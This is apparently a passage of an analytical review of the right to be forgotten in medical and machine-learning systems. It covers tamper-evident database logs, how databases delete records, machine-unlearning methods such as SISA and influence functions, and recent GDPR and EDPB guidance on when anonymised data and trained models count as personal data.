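The design in the papers on the doctor in the loop conflicts with the right to be forgotten, which the papers do not discuss. Suppose a patient validly asks a hospital to erase a record. If the hospital deletes it in the usual way, the database logs the deletion, but earlier log entries still contain the patient's data. If the hospital removes those entries too, the next check will report tampering. *Can we trust machine learning results?*, a later article by Holzinger, Mak, Kieseberg and colleagues, names transaction mechanisms and replication among the database features that make deletion difficult. Kieseberg's witnesses depend on these same mechanisms, but the article does not mention the connection.

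In the version based on the transaction log, the verified database becomes the new starting point after each check, and the old log entries can be discarded. The hospital could therefore delete the record, wait for the next check, and then have the old log and backups destroyed. But it would also lose the evidence about that patient's treatment, which could leave the doctor unprotected in a later dispute.

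The replication version keeps the database's whole history, which Kieseberg and colleagues presented as an advantage. That history would include every patient who had asked to be forgotten. Removing one patient's data would be awkward, because the fixed-length blocks don't line up with individual entries, and one block may contain parts of several patients' records.

A compromise might be to delete an entry's data but keep its witness. In the example, the third party needs w₁ but not the patient's weight to check the second entry, so the rest of the chain would still work. The third party would have to approve every such deletion, or a forger could pass off tampering as erasure. It would also have to destroy the old seed and continue from a later number. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the seed could try every plausible weight until one produced w₁. The hospital might not have to erase everything,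 because Article 17 makes an exception for data needed in legal claims. That exception could cover the record of a disputed treatment, but it would less clearly justify keeping every routine entry indefinitely.

The collaboration later turned from protecting a system's records to controlling the system itself. In *Controllable AI* (2023), Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues argued that people should not consider any AI system trustworthy, and need ways to detect a malfunction and regain control. In a follow-up article, *Controllable artificial intelligence*, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger gave cancer detection with a doctor in the loop as an example of a system that would be difficult or impossible to make trustworthy by the usual definitions.

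## How does their account of data deletion and EU law hold up now?

In August 2016 Malle and colleagues described three layers of storage, each harder to delete from than the last. Customer-facing databases hold people's full records, which an organisation can find and erase. Deleting from archives and backups is no harder technically, but staff must make sure that restoring a copy doesn't bring erased records back. Statistical databases and data prepared for machine learning are the hardest, because they often hold only unlinked fragments, which might force an organisation to rebuild everything after each request. They mentioned in passing that deletion also could not reach results already calculated from such data, which would include trained models.

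### Why databases resist deletion

Kieseberg's later articles suggest that even the customer-facing layer is less simple than this. Besides the transaction logs and replicated copies mentioned earlier, Holzinger, Mak and colleagues said the need for speed makes deletion harder. A database uses parts of the stored content as search keys and arranges them in a tree to make searches fast, so removing an entry disturbs the structure. To save time, the database usually just drops a deleted entry from the index and marks its space as free.

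They also warned that changing the data behind a learning system can make its earlier decisions impossible to reproduce, which is a problem if a court later asks how the system reached one.

Fosch Villaronga and colleagues illustrated ordinary deletion with MySQL, where the records on a page of the database form a chain, each pointing to the next. To delete a record, MySQL redirects the pointer that led to it and adds the record to a list of free spaces. The data stay on the disk until something overwrites them, which can take a long time because it is often quicker for a database to add new records at the end. Overwriting the data at once would make one deletion take more work than several insertions.

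The GDPR does not define "erasure", so the three authors asked how completely data must be removed. Erasure could mean dropping a record from the index, overwriting it on the disk, removing it from logs and backups, or clearing it from every internal mechanism. The strictest reading could break the database, which relies on its transaction log to stay consistent. They concluded that it may be impossible to fulfil the legal aims of the right to be forgotten in AI environments.

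Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The MySQL example shows that thorough erasure is slow and resource-intensive in any large database, whether or not a learning system uses it. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Mechanical Mind*, Manab (2024) objected that the argument still treats data as entries in a table. A neural network spreads what it has learned over a huge number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and nobody knows which ones hold which information.

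The 2018 article also misdescribes the experiments it relies on. It states that the 2016 team deleted records at random, but the team chose them for their informative attribute values. The article calls k-anonymised data "practically worthless" at higher privacy levels, whereas Malle and colleagues were surprised in September 2017 by how well classifiers still performed at k = 200.

### Removing a record from a trained model

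In 2015, before the Graz group began its deletion experiments, Cao and Yang proposed a partial answer to Manab's problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on a small number of sums rather than directly on each record. To remove a person's influence, the program subtracts that person's contribution from each sum and recalculates the model, without training it again.

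Suppose a classifier is trained on 250 high earners, 150 of them married, so it estimates that 60% of high earners are married. One of the 150 asks to be forgotten. Without reprocessing anyone else's data, the program subtracts one from both totals and gets 149/249, or 59.8%, exactly the figure it would have calculated without that record. On a malware detector that took over a day to retrain, Cao and Yang's method took less than a second.

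Neither the August 2016 paper nor *DO NOT DISTURB?* cites Cao and Yang's work, although it listed support vector machines among the suitable algorithms and one of the group's four classifiers was of that type. The group's experiments give an organisation an idea of how well its classifier will perform after a deletion, but they don't show how to update the classifier without retraining it.

Cao and Yang's approach would also have eased the problem with statistical databases. If such a database stores only totals, an organisation can subtract a person's record from them without rebuilding anything, but it has to do so before erasing the record from the customer database.

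The method has not solved the problem for modern AI. According to *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, a 2024 survey, it works poorly for deep neural networks because the number of statistics required grows exponentially.

#### Exact unlearning

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes exact from approximate methods. Exact unlearning has to produce a model indistinguishable, down to its parameters, from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining does this by definition but takes a lot of computation. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the computation by dividing the data into separate parts, or shards, training a small model on each, and combining the models' predictions.

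Suppose training on 30,000 records takes 100 hours, and the time is proportional to the number of records. With ten shards of 3,000, a single deletion request means retraining one small model, which takes 10 hours. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If n requests fall at random among S shards, the expected number of models to retrain is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^n\right).$$

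Ten requests affect about 6.5 of the ten shards, so retraining takes about 65 hours. Fifty requests affect nearly all of them, so sharding saves almost no time. Slicing can save more. The program trains each model on its shard in stages and saves a copy of the model before each stage, so it can restart from the last copy trained without the deleted record.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. This should matter little for the adult census records, since random deletion hardly affected the group's classifiers. A hospital with records from 200 patients with a rare disease could not divide them into ten shards so easily.

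#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the existing model so that it resembles a retrained one. A common technique uses an influence function, which estimates what the parameters would have been without a record z:

$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

Here θ is the current parameters and n is the number of records. The term ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the direction of parameter change that would most increase the model's error on z, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around θ.

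A small example shows how this can fall short. The model is the average age of four people aged 20, 30, 40 and 90, which is 45. The 90-year-old asks to be forgotten. For an average, the formula amounts to adding (45 − 90)/4, which gives 33.75, while retraining on the other three people would give 30. The difference of 3.75 years is a trace of the person who left, and anyone who knew the other three ages and the method could work back to 90. With thousands of records the trace in an average would be tiny, but the error for a neural network is much less predictable and can be far larger.

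Kolpakov, in *The AI right to unlearn*, likewise warns that the cheaper methods often leave traces, and that experts don't agree on what would prove that erasure succeeded. (Kolpakov counts retraining on shards among these methods, but that method is exact if the small models stay separate.) *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) cites an attack that uses such traces to breach people's privacy. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) cites a finding that unlearning fails to undo data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Cao and Yang had hoped that unlearning would help with such attacks.

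Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data*, an April 2026 article, says existing methods are unsuitable for routine use in large systems. It adds that removing one record can change how well a model serves a group of people. With genetic data, a model can also retain patterns learned from a family after one member's record is removed.

The method of Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez goes back to a model trained on anonymised data, so it does not need to estimate one record's influence. However, the anonymised version of the forgotten record still influenced that model. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the anonymised data count as anonymous under the law.

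### Exceptions to erasure

The group's legal claims have held up less well than its account of storage. The wrong starting date for the GDPR, 1 June 2018, is a small slip, though a persistent one: *Human-Centered Interactive Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) repeats it. The more serious mistake is the claim in *Interactive Anonymization* that only organisations that anonymise data before analysing them are exempt from erasure. Article 17(3) lists several other exceptions. An organisation may refuse to erase data that it needs for

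- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation or a task in the public interest;
- public health;
- archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics, if erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it;
- legal claims.

Kieseberg mentions most of these in his 2018 article with Fosch Villaronga and Li. The research exception bears directly on the group's complaint that the law seriously impedes research, but it is narrow, and the group's own results make it harder to use. If a classifier hardly changes when thousands of randomly chosen records are removed, a researcher can't easily argue that one ordinary deletion request will ruin a study, though the argument would be stronger for a study of a dozen patients.

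The 2018 article also overstates when consent is required. It says that anyone analysing personal data in a trusted environment needs the informed consent of the people concerned for each analysis, but consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, stressed in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that no ground ranks above the others. A company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests instead, if the processing is necessary and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's. Health data need an additional justification, but this doesn't have to be consent either.

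Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, places anonymous information outside the regulation, so anonymisation isn't strictly an exception to erasure. But the EDPB points out in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that anonymising personal data is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis. An organisation that keeps the originals still has all its duties towards them. The group's second option, anonymising everything in advance, would therefore end a company's erasure duties only if it also gave up the originals. It could then no longer prepare a new anonymised version for another purpose.

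### Does the law treat k-anonymous data as anonymous?

The EDPB adopted the draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 and opened them to public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). They follow a September 2025 Court of Justice judgment, *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to a consultancy. The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The SRB could still identify the people, so it had to tell them who would receive their data.

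Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. If a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute that can't identify the patients, the institute may have no duty to erase them, while the hospital does. An institute that only carries out the hospital's instructions must treat the records as personal, because the hospital can identify the patients. The 2018 article's view that pseudonymisation has no legal benefit is therefore out of date for some recipients.

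The EDPB proposes three tests. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. The k-anonymous table of six patients in the first section (k = 3) shows how such data might do on these tests.

No record isolation means that no combination of values in the data may belong to only one person. Boris shares his age range and partial postcode with two others, but he is the only one of the three with diabetes, so his full row is unique and the table fails. This matters more if the table has other medical columns, because a colleague who knew about Boris's diabetes could find his row and read the rest.

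**No linkage** means that nobody should be able to connect the data with information about the same person from elsewhere. The EDPB considers this condition likely to be met by data such as survey answers without demographic details. The adult dataset consists almost entirely of demographic details, although coarser values make them harder to match.

The **no inference** test requires that the data not reveal anything about a person that depends on that person's own record. Eva's group reveals her migraine, as the first section explained. One way to check whether this depends on her record is to anonymise the data again without her. The five remaining people are too few for two groups of three, so they must form one group, in which two have migraine. Eva's migraine is no longer certain, so the certainty came from her record, and the table fails this test too.

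The EDPB adds that a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. One person in Eva's position could therefore bring the whole table under the GDPR, unless the organisation handles the anonymous part separately.

K-anonymity can still be part of an adequate solution, especially if few people have access to the data and the groups contain varied diagnoses. But a value of k doesn't settle the legal question. Europe's data protection authorities had warned in their 2014 opinion on anonymisation that k-anonymity protects against singling people out but not against linkage or inference. The group's experiments therefore probably understate how much machine-learning performance is lost when data are anonymised enough to escape erasure duties, at least with the same algorithm. That supports the group's advice to keep the original data and delete records on request.

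### Can a trained model contain personal data?

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether an AI model trained on personal data could count as anonymous. The EDPB replied that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely either that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set from it or that its responses to queries would reveal such data, even unintentionally. In a 2025 presentation, the EDPB's secretariat summed up this standard as "the bar is high".

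The group's four classifiers might differ in how much they retain about individuals. A logistic regression reduces the data on 30,000 people to one weight for each attribute value, which leaves little room for personal details. The trees in a random forest can keep splitting the data until a branch describes only one person.

An accurate guess about someone does not prove that a model contains their data. Cao and Yang cite a system for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, from which an attacker with some demographic information could infer a patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. If the attack works just as well on patients who were never in the training data, the model has revealed a general medical pattern. A researcher could check this by comparing the original model with one trained without the patient. The EDPB's draft guidelines suggest the same kind of comparison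 for anonymised datasets, and this comparison is also the standard for exact unlearning.

If a model is anonymous, an organisation that receives a valid erasure request only has to delete the person's stored record. If it is not, the right to erasure can extend to the model, and the organisation may have to retrain it or find an unlearning method that satisfies the authorities.

The same reasoning changes the 2016 account of the hardest storage layer. Fragments that nobody can realistically trace to a person are anonymous, so the organisation does not have to rebuild its database to remove them. Even if the fragments are still personal data, the right to erasure does not apply under Article 11 of the GDPR where the organisation can show that it cannot identify the person, unless that person supplies information that makes it possible. An unusual combination of values may still identify someone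 after the link to them is lost. Rebuilding is most likely to be needed when the fragments are detailed enough to recognise a person but the organisation has no efficient way to remove them.

Competitors outside Europe may have such duties too. The United States has no federal right to erasure, but California gives consumers a right to deletion. According to the Stanford Law School article, the state's definition of personal information also covers AI systems that can output it.
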